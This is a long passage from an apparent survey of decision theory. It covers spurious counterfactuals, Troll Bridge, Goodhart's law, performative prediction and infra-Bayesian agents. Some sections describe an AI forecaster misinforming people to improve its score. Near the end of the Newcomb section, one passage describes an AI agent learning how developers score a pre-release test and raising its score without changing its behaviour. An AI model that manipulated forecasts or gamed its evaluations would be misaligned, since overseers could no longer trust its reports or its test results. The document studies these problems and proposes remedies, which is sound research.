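The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. It has made no logical error, and P is true. PA also proves the sensible sentence, with x = 5 and y = 10, but the agent's program acts on the other one. Giving the agent more time to search doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

A spurious counterfactual is an agent's conclusion that an act would turn out badly, when the agent can reach that conclusion only because it won't take the act. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes the general pattern, in which an agent becomes sure which act it will take, infers that any alternative would be terrible, and so takes the act it was sure of.

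Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the fault to comparing acts. An agent that takes any act it can prove will earn at least $7 is safe, because it needs to prove only one statement, about the act it actually takes. An agent that keeps to a default unless it can prove another act is better is vulnerable. Suppose its default is to take the $10. If it proves "if I take the $10, I get $1" and so takes the $5, the statement it proved is true because it didn't take the $10.

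Löb's theorem can also make a good outcome self-fulfilling. Levine describes FairBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If PA can prove φ, each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so φ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ, and both cooperate. FairBots with a limit on proof length also cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked an argument of this kind by computer, using the proof language Lean 4, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Levine lists finding an explicit limit as an open problem.

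### Changing the beliefs or the search

Leaving the agent slightly uncertain of its act, because its hardware could fail, prevents the division by zero. But it doesn't make the agent's beliefs about the other act sensible, as Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic ray example showed. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent that took the $10 and blamed a cosmic ray would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. Uncertainty about the problem doesn't block Löb's theorem either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same proof on the assumption that it does.

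An agent could also look for short proofs first and act on the first comparison it finds, whichever bill that comparison favours. This works in the simple problem, because proving that the $5 bill yields $5 and the $10 bill yields $10 takes only a few lines. It can fail when the payoffs come from a long calculation, even if the results are the same. A straightforward proof then has to follow the calculation, while a spurious one can bypass it and stay short, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

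Soares and Fallenstein describe a more successful search, which they call proof-based UDT. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it goes through its policies looking for a proof that following one would produce that outcome, and it adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. In their example, a blackmailer has the agent's source code and demands $100 million, threatening $150 million in damage. The best outcome is to lose nothing. The agent finds no proof that a policy of paying achieves this. It adopts a policy of refusing because it can prove that the blackmailer's copy of the code would also refuse, so the threat would never come and the agent would lose nothing.

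Spurious proofs don't harm this agent. If Peano arithmetic (PA) could prove that the agent wouldn't adopt some policy, it could also prove that adopting the policy leads to the best outcome, since a false statement implies anything. The agent would then adopt that policy, contradicting the first proof, unless it had already found another policy that achieves the best outcome.

But this protection depends on the agent evaluating itself. Suppose High, Medium and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and a program always outputs "Low". PA can prove that the program doesn't output "Medium", and so can prove that outputting "Medium" would yield 3. The search may therefore select Medium as the program's best option. Proof-based UDT also needs unlimited computing power, and it can't prove which outcome an action would lead to if that depends on chance.

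An agent can also lose by predicting too well. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game from the programmer Vladimir Slepnev in which a human and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. A human who has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because it would get nothing if it wrote a higher number.

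A third kind of search adds a rule Fallenstein calls "playing chicken". If the agent proves that it won't take an act, it takes that act immediately. As long as PA is consistent, the agent can then never prove that it won't take the $10, so it can't dismiss the $10 because of such a proof.

### Learning from random acts

An agent that explores takes a random act with some small probability ε. Every act then has a positive probability, so after enough rounds the agent will have tried each one and seen that taking the $10 yields $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it may treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds.

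Random trials work well in cases of causal Goodhart like the dog's barometer, where the outcome doesn't depend on why the agent acted. But they can mislead an agent whose character other people can judge. Suppose an agent applies for work as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer wants a guard that won't steal, but will overlook a rare random theft. A shift pays $100, a theft brings in another $50, and the agent steals at random on 1% of its shifts. It earns $150 on shifts with a theft and $100 on the others, so it concludes from its records that stealing is more profitable. If it then makes stealing its normal behaviour, the interviewer will see this in the code and won't hire it, and it will earn nothing.

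The records are accurate, but they describe thefts by an agent that is nearly always honest. The interviewer responds to the agent's policy, and exploration barely changes that policy.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a problem that neither playing chicken nor exploration solves, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets +10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for wading through a stream. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the first version, this happens only if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs of what each act yields and takes the act with the highest proven utility. Let φ be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

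1. Suppose PA can prove φ, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. Given its code, the agent must also have proved that crossing yields +10 or 0.
3. Crossing can't yield two different amounts, so PA can prove that the agent doesn't cross. But PA can also trace the program and prove that it does. PA is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA can prove φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.

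The agent wades through the stream instead of crossing the bridge. Demski doesn't object to this choice, because an agent that relies on proof can't establish that its own logic is consistent. But the agent's certainty that crossing would end in an explosion seems wrong, as though walking over a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

An agent that reasons with probabilities also makes the wrong choice. Demski gives an EDT agent a form of the chicken rule, under which it crosses if it assigns crossing a probability of zero, and the troll sets off the explosion only if the agent crosses for that reason. If the harm from the explosion were only 0.000001, an agent that was 99% sure it would cross for a good reason should value crossing at about 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. But a similar proof makes the agent certain that crossing would lead to the explosion, so it refuses to cross however small the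 harm.

Experience doesn't protect the agent either. Demski considers an agent that explores and uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The troll now also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses to explore. This agent may cross safely for a long time, earning +10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. A reinforcement learning agent that doesn't reason logically might also never learn to cross if it only tried crossing to explore. But if it started out expecting crossing to go well, it would cross safely every time.

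Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". Inconsistent logic corresponds to the lesion because it would lead to both the crossing and the explosion. Proof-based agents resemble EDT agents because both evaluate an act by adding it to what they already know.

A reader defends the agent in a comment, arguing that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is safe, and so that its logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can prove. Demski replies that a chess player should work out where a move leads before deciding that only a madman would make it. Otherwise she may avoid the move because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because she avoids it. That is a reasonable demand on counterfactuals, although in this case the troll does respond to the agent's reasons.

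Demski can't simply drop the chicken rule, because spurious proofs of the five-and-ten kind are much more common than trolls. He accepts that such trolls are unlikely to matter in practice and uses the case to test theories of counterfactuals, a test his own theory doesn't clearly pass. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, as in EDT, because otherwise he can construct bets that exploit the agent. He still calls Troll Bridge "real and concerning", since EDT agents behave foolishly in it.

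### What would follow from a different output

FDT and UDT both need logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be true if a computation returned a different output from its actual one. This causes little difficulty in Newcomb's problem, where the forecast matches the agent's procedure by stipulation. An agent in the real world would have to work out for itself what depends on its procedure. Soares and Fallenstein ask how it would recognise its own algorithm written in a different programming language, or handle an opponent that copies it only 80% of the time. They wrote in 2015 that no satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals existed, and theorists still haven't agreed on one.

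A counterpossible is a conditional that begins by supposing something impossible. Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most people don't need counterpossibles to reason about what their decision algorithms return. A person who doesn't know her algorithm can suppose that, whichever algorithm she has, it returns "one box". This could be true, because she might have had a different algorithm. Schwarz's proposal about kinds of agent works in much the same way. But an AI system may know its source code and be certain that it would be running that code whatever it chose. It then has to suppose something mathematically impossible, so it needs a counterpossible.

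Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks even this problem is solvable. Philosophers have tried solutions such as adding impossible worlds to the usual theory of conditionals or putting necessary facts into causal graphs. Kocurek prefers to treat an impossible supposition as a change in what some of its words mean. The agent then asks what would follow under the new meaning, and probabilities can still obey the ordinary rules. But the agent would have to choose among a vast number of possible reinterpretations, and Kocurek leaves open how best to solve the problem.

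Logicians are still refining these accounts. On the standard theory, every claim about what would have happened if Hobbes had squared the circle is true, because squaring the circle is impossible. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, avoid this result and distinguish between kinds of impossibility. They reason that gold would still be a metal if it had atomic number 50, because that supposition is impossible but doesn't contradict logic. Their system uses a function that selects the relevant worlds for each supposition. The logic restricts this function but doesn't fully specify it, so an FDT agent can't use the logic alone to work out what would change if its code returned "one box".

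*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* assumes particular dependencies between the agents' policies, then looks for behaviour in which each agent responds best to the others given those dependencies. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can meet this condition. However, the agents must already agree on how to evaluate the counterfactuals, which is the point in dispute. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time. Earlier work on agents that rely on proof ran into Löb's theorem, so the paper sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility, under several versions of UDT.

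*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* abandons logical counterfactuals. Its agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. It then looks for processes in the world that match its own decision process closely enough to test, for example by comparing code or trying many inputs. It acts as though it controlled both processes if it would do better that way, allowing for the chance that they don't match. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, suppose the agent otherwise expects its twin to defect. Defecting is then worth $1,000. If the agent gives probability p to the match, cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000, so it cooperates when p is above 0.001.

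MacAskill objected that there may be no fact about whether two calculators run the same algorithm if one prints a minus sign wherever the other doesn't. The pragmatic agent doesn't need such a fact, because it can translate one calculator's answers into the other's. This seems a sensible way to build an agent, and it handles copies and simulations well. But according to the proposal itself, an agent could run into contradictions if it assumed it could find a match whenever one existed, since finding one might amount to proving its own consistency. An agent that finds no match falls back on CDT, so two agents with the same goals may choose differently if one is better at finding matches.

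## Forecasts and measures that change what they measure

Newcomb's predictor keeps its forecast hidden until the agent has chosen, so the forecast can't alter the choice. But people hear about public forecasts and official targets, and change what they do in response. Goodhart stated his law after seeing this happen to central banks.

### The monetary targets of the 1970s

In the early 1970s several central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the quantity of money. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each bank tended to target the measure of money whose relationship with national income in cash terms had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart made his remark at a conference in Sydney that year, as a throwaway line based on "some limited empirical observation".

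The British figures show one way this can happen. The Bank of England had equations that predicted how much money people and firms would hold. According to *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, narrow money (M1, mainly cash and current accounts) stayed close to the predictions from late 1971 to early 1974, but broad money (M3, which adds other bank deposits) kept growing faster than predicted. A reform in 1971 had let the banks compete for deposits. Before that, they had agreed to fix the gap between the interest rates on loans and on deposits, so there was no past data on what would happen if the gap changed. After the reform, the gap sometimes turned negative, and firms could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money in another. This added to M3 without adding to anyone's spending.

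Luck may explain some of the disappointment. A bank that picks the steadiest-looking of several relationships will tend to pick one that is less steady than it looked, which is regressional Goodhart. But this effect alone would only make the chosen measure about as unreliable as the others, and Goodhart observed that the chosen measures did worse.

The economist Robert Lucas gave a fuller explanation in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. A relationship in past data depends on how people behaved under past policy, and a new policy gives them reasons to behave differently. Goodhart accepts that this is the core of his law, but he thinks the law also covers the behaviour of officials. Officials who have set a target want to show they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the firms they regulate.

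Lucas's point goes beyond the difference between conditioning and intervening. A central bank that tightens credit for one month without warning intervenes on an act. If it announces that it will always tighten credit when M3 grows too fast, it intervenes on its policy, and people respond to the policy before the bank tightens credit. An experiment with unannounced tightening wouldn't reveal the effect of announcing the rule.

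### The public as predictor

Under the theory of rational expectations, people forecast government policy as well as their information allows, without systematic errors. Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter (1982) applied Newcomb's problem to these forecasts in *Rational expectations of government policy*. Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, called the theory "a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem".

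In Broome's case, a government decides whether to expand the money supply. An unexpected expansion raises employment. An expected one causes only inflation, because people have already allowed for it. If people expect an expansion that never comes, there is a recession. The utilities in the table are illustrative but follow Broome's ranking.

| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
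|---|---|---|
| Don't expand | No change (2) | Recession (0) |
| Expand | Higher employment (3) | Inflation (1) |

Expanding corresponds to taking both boxes. It is better by 1 in each column, so a CDT government that takes the public's expectations as fixed will expand. If the public foresees this, the government gets 1, but it would have got 2 if it were the sort of government that doesn't expand. If the public is right with probability R whatever the government does, expanding has an expected value of 3 − 2R and holding back has an expected value of 2R. An EDT government that takes R as the probability that the public has predicted its own choice therefore holds back when R is above 0.75.

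"Perfect" seems too strong, though. If the public forecasts policy from economic data that the government also has, the government may learn nothing further about the public's expectations from its own choice. An EDT government would then expand too, by the reasoning of the tickle defence. The government can also read people's expectations in surveys and bond prices, which puts it in the position of the agent with transparent boxes. And a government that makes this choice every year has an ordinary causal reason for restraint, since this year's expansion will raise next year's expectations. The closest match to Newcomb's problem is a single decision by a government that can't see what the public expects.

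An FDT government would want to know how people form their expectations. It would not expand if analysts predicted policy by working through its reasoning. If they only extrapolated last year's inflation, its present reasoning would not affect their forecasts, so it would expand.

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described in 1977. A government does better if it can bind itself to a policy before people form their expectations, just as a CDT agent would pay for a contract to take one box. Many governments have since handed monetary policy to independent central banks with published inflation targets, but a central bank can also be tempted to depart from its policy. A commentary at Econlib compares a central bank whose inflation rate has overshot its 2% target with a chooser tempted to treat "bygones as bygones" and take both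 boxes.

### When a forecast changes the event

A forecast can also directly influence the event it predicts. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call such forecasts performative and provide a general way to analyse them.

Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises once people have responded to that model, and ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on a case Z. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the cases that it brings about:

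θ_S = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_S)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model faces the cases that it would itself bring about:

θ_O = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

The two searches differ only in that D stays fixed in the first and moves with θ in the second. Stability resembles ratifiability because in both, the agent holds fixed what its expected choice implies and then looks for a better option.

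Suppose that publishing a forecast p gives an event a chance of 0.2 + 0.5p, and that the forecaster's penalty is the squared error. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is (y − p)². Writing q for the event's chance, the expected penalty is

q(1 − q) + (q − p)² = 0.2 + 0.1p

| Forecast | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
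| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.30 |

Only a forecast of 0.4 is accurate, and it is the stable point. A forecast of 0 is false but has a lower expected error, because it makes the event rarer and rare events are easier to predict. The penalty is therefore only a proxy for informing people, and a forecaster that knows its own influence can improve its score by misinforming them.

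This influence is causal, so the example doesn't separate CDT from EDT. A forecaster that knows the formula and cares only about its score will publish 0 under either theory. The example does separate learners that model their influence from learners that treat the last frequency they observed as fixed. If a learner of the second type starts by forecasting 0, it sees the event 20% of the time and forecasts 0.2, then sees it 30% of the time and forecasts 0.3. Its next forecasts are 0.35 and 0.375, and later ones approach 0.4.

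Perdomo and colleagues prove that this kind of retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. They also show that under similar conditions the stable and optimal points are close together. In the example, if the forecast's influence were 0.1p instead of 0.5p, the accurate forecast would be 0.22 and the best-scoring one 0.19.

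The best-scoring forecast can also be more extreme than the actual chance. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, some coins favour heads, others favour tails to the same degree, and each coin's bias grows with the strength of the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the accurate forecast for a coin that favours heads is 0.75. A forecast of 0.83 raises the actual chance to only 0.77, but the expected squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833 because the outcome has become more certain.

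Both examples require people to keep responding in the same way. Perdomo and colleagues assume that they do, but this assumption is open to Lucas's critique. People who notice that the forecaster publishes 0 every time would probably stop listening, and it would lose its influence. The false forecast is a more lasting threat when it is hard to check, or when the forecaster needs to shade it only slightly.

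The optimal model is also harder to find than a stable one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produces, but finding the optimal model usually means learning how people would respond to every alternative. Ordinary retraining is therefore unlikely to find it. A learner that tries many forecasts on the public and keeps those that score best could find it without explicitly representing its own influence on people.

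### Accurate forecasts and self-fulfilling ones

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people's reactions to them can make them wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to show that at least one public forecast will still be accurate after people react to it. Their proofs assume that people's reactions change without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. Without this assumption, an accurate forecast may not exist. Suppose a town reinforces its river banks whenever the forecast chance of a flood is 0.5 or higher, which cuts the actual chance from 0.9 to 0.1. Any forecast below 0.5 is then too low, and any other forecast is too high.

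*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster allowed to randomise can always learn to be accurate in a certain sense, even when people respond abruptly to its forecasts. In the flood example, it could forecast 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. The average forecast would then match the flood rate of 0.5, so a test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike would detect no error, even though floods follow 90% of the forecasts of 0.49. This kind of accuracy is of little use to anyone deciding whether to move their furniture upstairs.

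Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can pass all such tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose, for example, that a bank run happens with exactly the probability that the forecaster announces. A forecast of 0.5 gives the correct probability, but the outcome is a coin toss and the expected squared error is 0.25, the worst possible here. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are also correct, and both have an error of zero, so a forecaster that cares only about its score has no reason to prefer saving the bank to ruining it.

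Requiring honesty doesn't settle the matter either, since every forecast in this example is honest. Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem also allows more than one correct prediction. If the agent would take one box on seeing the million and both on finding Box B empty, the predictor would be right whether it filled the box or left it empty. Drescher's rule removes this choice by requiring the predictor to consider what the agent would do if the box were full.

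Accuracy is the wrong goal for some forecasts. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which pupils may fail to graduate in order to help them. The districts want these predictions of failure to turn out wrong. Perdomo notes that a designer can choose a loss function that rewards good outcomes instead of accurate forecasts. The designer then has to specify which outcomes are good, and so again faces the difficulty of writing a safe proxy.

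### Scoring a forecaster that has influence

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a counterfactual oracle to remove the incentive to manipulate. Its operators sometimes hide its forecast at random, and they score it only on those occasions. Suppose that in the running example the event has a chance of 0.2 when nobody reads the forecast and 0.3 when people do. The forecaster does best by announcing 0.2, because its influence on readers never affects its score. The operators then have an honest answer about a world in which nobody read the forecast, which may be what they need to decide whether to act on a warning. The method requires that the forecaster care only about the current round. Otherwise it might use a forecast that people read to make later events easier to predict.

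Another approach changes the scoring formula. In 2023 Oesterheld and colleagues showed that if a forecast's influence on a yes-or-no event is limited, some scoring rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close as one likes to an accurate one. They also showed that this is impossible in general with three or more outcomes. One suitable rule pays the forecaster

e^(Kp) · (1 + K(y − p))

where K sets how steeply the reward grows with the forecast. Without any influence, the forecaster maximises its expected reward by reporting the true chance. In the running example its best report is 0.4 + 1/K. With K = 10 it announces 0.5 when the actual chance is 0.45, and with K = 100 it announces 0.41 when the chance is 0.405. The drawback is the range of the rewards. With K = 100, rewards for forecasts near 0.9 are about 10²¹ times as large as rewards for forecasts near 0.41, so a single high forecast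 could outweigh everything else the forecaster ever did.

Rubi Hudson has proposed competition between forecasters as a third solution. Two forecasters with the same information announce p₁ and p₂, and each earns the other's squared error minus its own. If the public responds to the average of the two forecasts, the first forecaster's expected reward works out as

(0.4p₁ − 0.5p₁²) − (0.4p₂ − 0.5p₂²)

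This is highest at p₁ = 0.4 whatever the other forecaster announces, and the same holds for p₂, so both tell the truth. Making the event rarer no longer helps a forecaster, because it also makes the rival's task easier. The forecasters can't gain by colluding, since one's gain is the other's loss. But in the bank run, where the event's chance equals the average forecast, both rewards are zero for every pair of forecasts. Competition removes the incentive to lie here, but the forecasters can still decide whether the bank survives.

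### People who change what the predictor reads

When a navigation system forecasts that a road will be quiet and many drivers follow it there, they unintentionally make the forecast wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues use this example to argue that performative prediction is broader than Goodhart's law. In adversarial Goodhart, by contrast, somebody exploits the measure on purpose. Strategic classification is the study of cases in which people alter the features that a predictor uses to classify them.

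Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, describes the standard model as a game in which the decision-maker moves first. It announces a rule f, such as a minimum credit score. A person with features x then reports the features x′ that maximise

value(x′; f) − cost(x, x′)

where the value is what she gains from the rule's verdict and the cost is what she spends on changing her features.

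Suppose that applicants' credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that only those who start with a score of 60 or more will repay. A loan is worth 10 to an applicant. Raising her score by a point costs her 1 and has no effect on whether she will repay. If the lender sets the bar at 60, everyone between 50 and 60 pays to reach it, and a fifth of the approved applicants won't repay. If the lender anticipates this and sets the bar at 70, only applicants who started above 60 find it worthwhile to qualify, and the lender makes no mistakes. But those who started between 60 and 70 must now spend an average of 5 each to qualify, even though they would have repaid anyway.

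A lender that doesn't think ahead does worse. If it raises the bar one point at a time in response to the defaults it sees, it will stop at about 65, although 70 is optimal. At that point, half of the applicants who have climbed exactly to the bar are reliable. Rejecting them all would cause as many mistakes as it prevented, so the bar is stable there. Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024), in *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, describe the same contrast between stable and optimal rules in game-theoretic terms. A stable rule is a Nash equilibrium, in which each side responds best to what the other is doing. An optimal rule is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side commits first and allows for the other's response.

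Some responses to a measure are real improvements rather than gaming. Podimata separates features that affect the outcome from those that are only correlated with it. A pupil who studies harder to pass an admissions test becomes a better candidate, but one who moves to a weaker school to improve her class rank doesn't. Somerstep and colleagues study a case in which people can change their features only by changing the outcome. Workers decide whether to acquire a skill, and their test results depend on whether they have it. In a simple model of this labour market, an employer that anticipates the workers' response earns more and ends up with a more skilled workforce than one that only reacts. But in a more detailed model, anticipating the response can leave workers worse off overall.

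### Whether anyone can fool Newcomb's predictor

These distinctions clarify what it means to assume that Newcomb's predictor is reliable. Suppose the predictor relies on a questionnaire, and the agent knows this before she fills it in. Her answers are like the credit scores, because she can change them without changing how many boxes she will take. She should claim to be a one-boxer and then take both boxes. All four theories recommend this, because her answers cause the forecast and her later choice doesn't affect it. Once enough people do this, the questionnaire stops predicting anything, even if it was accurate among people who had nothing to gain from lying.

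A predictor that examines her decision procedure is more like the skills test. She can change what it finds only by changing how she will choose. Newcomb's problem needs either a predictor of this type or an agent who doesn't learn about the game until the examination is over.

Many real predictors would lie between these extremes, and the agent might sometimes fool them. Suppose that sincere one-boxers convince the predictor with probability 0.99 and that a pretender does so with probability b. The sincere one-boxer expects $990,000. The pretender expects $1,000,000 · b + $1,000, minus any cost of pretending, so pretending is the better policy only if b is above 0.989, which is almost as high as the sincere one-boxer's 0.99.

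A CDT agent can gain a lot by pretending to be a one-boxer, even if the pretence is imperfect. She will take both boxes, so she can't be a sincere one-boxer without a binding contract. But if she can prepare before the examination, a pretence that works half the time raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $501,000. Deception therefore narrows the gap in expected winnings between CDT and the theories that recommend taking one box, and closes it if the agent can separate what the predictor reads from what she will do.

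Predictors often try to prevent gaming by keeping their rules secret. Podimata points out that most models of strategic classification assume people know the rule, although in practice they seldom know all of it. People may then try to work out the rest, and an AI agent might do the same. Suppose developers use an agent's score on a pre-release test to forecast how it will behave elsewhere. If the agent works out how they score the test, it can raise its score without changing that behaviour.

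## Worst-case decision rules on both kinds of test

The lender that set its bar at 70 knew exactly how applicants would respond, but a real lender would have to guess, and their actual response might not be among the possibilities it had considered. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began developing infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents in this position.

As *Embedded Agency* pointed out, a Bayesian learner has little guarantee of choosing well if none of its hypotheses is exactly true. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a learner can still become confident in one of its false hypotheses. The paper adds that reinforcement learning usually assumes that the environment does not respond to the agent's policy, although human drivers, for example, learn to anticipate how a self-driving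 car behaves.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. For example, it might specify only that at least 60% of a certain group of applicants will repay. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about everything else, meaning that it assigns no probabilities to the ways the gaps might be filled. It judges each policy by the worst of those possibilities.

### The lower expectation

Let f be the return, which gives a value to every possible history of actions and observations. An affine measure a consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b, neither of which can be negative. It values the return at

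a(f) = λ · E_μ[f] + b

With λ = 1 and b = 0, this is an ordinary expected value. The scale λ and offset b matter only once the agent starts learning.

The agent's beliefs form a set Ψ of affine measures. The lower expectation of f is the smallest value that any member of the set gives it (strictly, the greatest lower bound). Since the world may respond to the policy π, the set can depend on π, and the agent chooses the policy that maximises

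min over a in Ψ(π) of a(f)

An agent that has weights for two hypotheses can still average them as a Bayesian would. Without weights, it puts both hypotheses in the set and chooses the action with the highest worst-case value across the set.

Aryal and colleagues illustrate this with two slot-machine arms whose chances of paying 1 may change every round, for unknown reasons. The first arm's chance stays between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The worst-case agent pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent needs a prior before it can choose, and some priors would lead it to pull the first arm. But a uniform prior leads it to pull the second, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, so the worst-case rule has no advantage over a sensible prior here.

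### Keeping the value of what did not happen

An observation can disrupt a worst-case agent's good plan by changing which case is worst. Suppose an operator has two theories about a machine and its alarm, but no probabilities for them. Under the first theory, most alarms are false, and under the second, alarms are rare but genuine.

| | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm today | 0.5 | 0.1 |
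| Value of the day if there is no alarm | 2 | 8 |
| Value if she keeps running after an alarm | 10 | 0 |
| Value if she shuts down after an alarm | 4 | 4 |

In the morning, a plan to keep running is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 under the first theory and 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2 under the second, so its worst case is 6. A plan to shut down is worth 3 under the first theory and 7.6 under the second, so its worst case is 3, and she plans to keep running.

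Then the alarm sounds. If she updates each theory separately by Bayes' rule and takes the worse result, running is worth 0 and shutting down is worth 4, so she abandons her plan. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this reversal in three steps:

1. She discards the histories without an alarm but doesn't rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The scale λ falls to 0.5 for the first theory and 0.1 for the second.
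2. She adds to each offset b what that theory expected from the discarded histories, which is 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the first and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for the second.
3. She shifts and rescales all the values together, so that a return of 0 everywhere has a lower expectation of 0 and a return of 1 everywhere has a lower expectation of 1. This doesn't affect how she ranks her options.

Before the third step, running is worth 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 6 under the first theory and 0.1 × 0 + 7.2 = 7.2 under the second. These values match the morning's figures, and she keeps running. Without the offsets, running would be worth 5 under the first theory and 0 under the second, and shutting down would be worth 2 and 0.4. The second theory would then determine her choice because it gave the alarm a low probability, which ought to count against the theory instead.

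*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that this agreement between earlier and later judgements holds in general. The update requires the agent to know what it would have done in the histories it has ruled out, but according to the post, real agents don't know this. If the set contains a single affine measure, the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

The consistency has the same drawback as updatelessness. The operator keeps the machine running during an alarm that may be genuine, partly because the second theory predicted a good day if the alarm stayed silent, even though she now knows she won't get that day.

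### Making the predictor accurate

An agent that follows a simple worst-case rule takes both of Newcomb's boxes. If it assigns no probabilities to the prediction, the worst result of taking one box is $0 and the worst result of taking both is $1,000. The agent would take one box only if its hypothesis connected the prediction with its policy.

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* makes the connection with a device called Nirvana. The hypothesis includes one world for each policy the predictor might have expected. If the agent ever departs from the expected policy, it receives an infinite reward. The minimum therefore never falls on a world where the agent would prove the predictor wrong, which leaves only accurate predictions. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* gets the same result without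 infinite rewards. Histories that contradict the prediction lose their probability, and the post interprets the missing probability as that of a logical contradiction.

This can look like building the answer into the problem, since the designer has told the agent that the predictor will be right. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* admits that its treatment of such problems is "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the correct hypothesis. Suppose instead that the agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly and this hypothesis is one of several it considers. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* points out that the agent must then learn to take one box for its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best policy, to become small.

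### Newcomb's problem in the 2026 experiments

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and tested it on Newcomb's problem. In their version, taking one box gives a reward of 10 if the predictor expected one box and 0 if it expected both. Taking both boxes gives 11 if the predictor expected one box and 1 if it expected both.

The agent considers a range of policies, each of which takes one box with some probability p. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

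q = p · (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

so the average reward is 10q + (1 − p). This rises with p if α is above 0.55 and falls if α is below it. At an accuracy of 0.9, for instance, always taking one box earns 9 and always taking both earns 2. In the simulations, the agent took one box above the threshold and both boxes below it. Aryal and colleagues report that the same method also finds the best policy in versions of Death in Damascus, including some that require a random choice.

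The agent was given all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and the paper says there was "nothing to be learned". The experiment therefore confirms that the program calculates correctly, but not that an agent could discover it was facing a predictor. It doesn't test worst-case reasoning either, because when the problem is fully specified, each policy has only one expected value, which is therefore also its worst case.

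### Whether it one-boxes for a better reason than EDT

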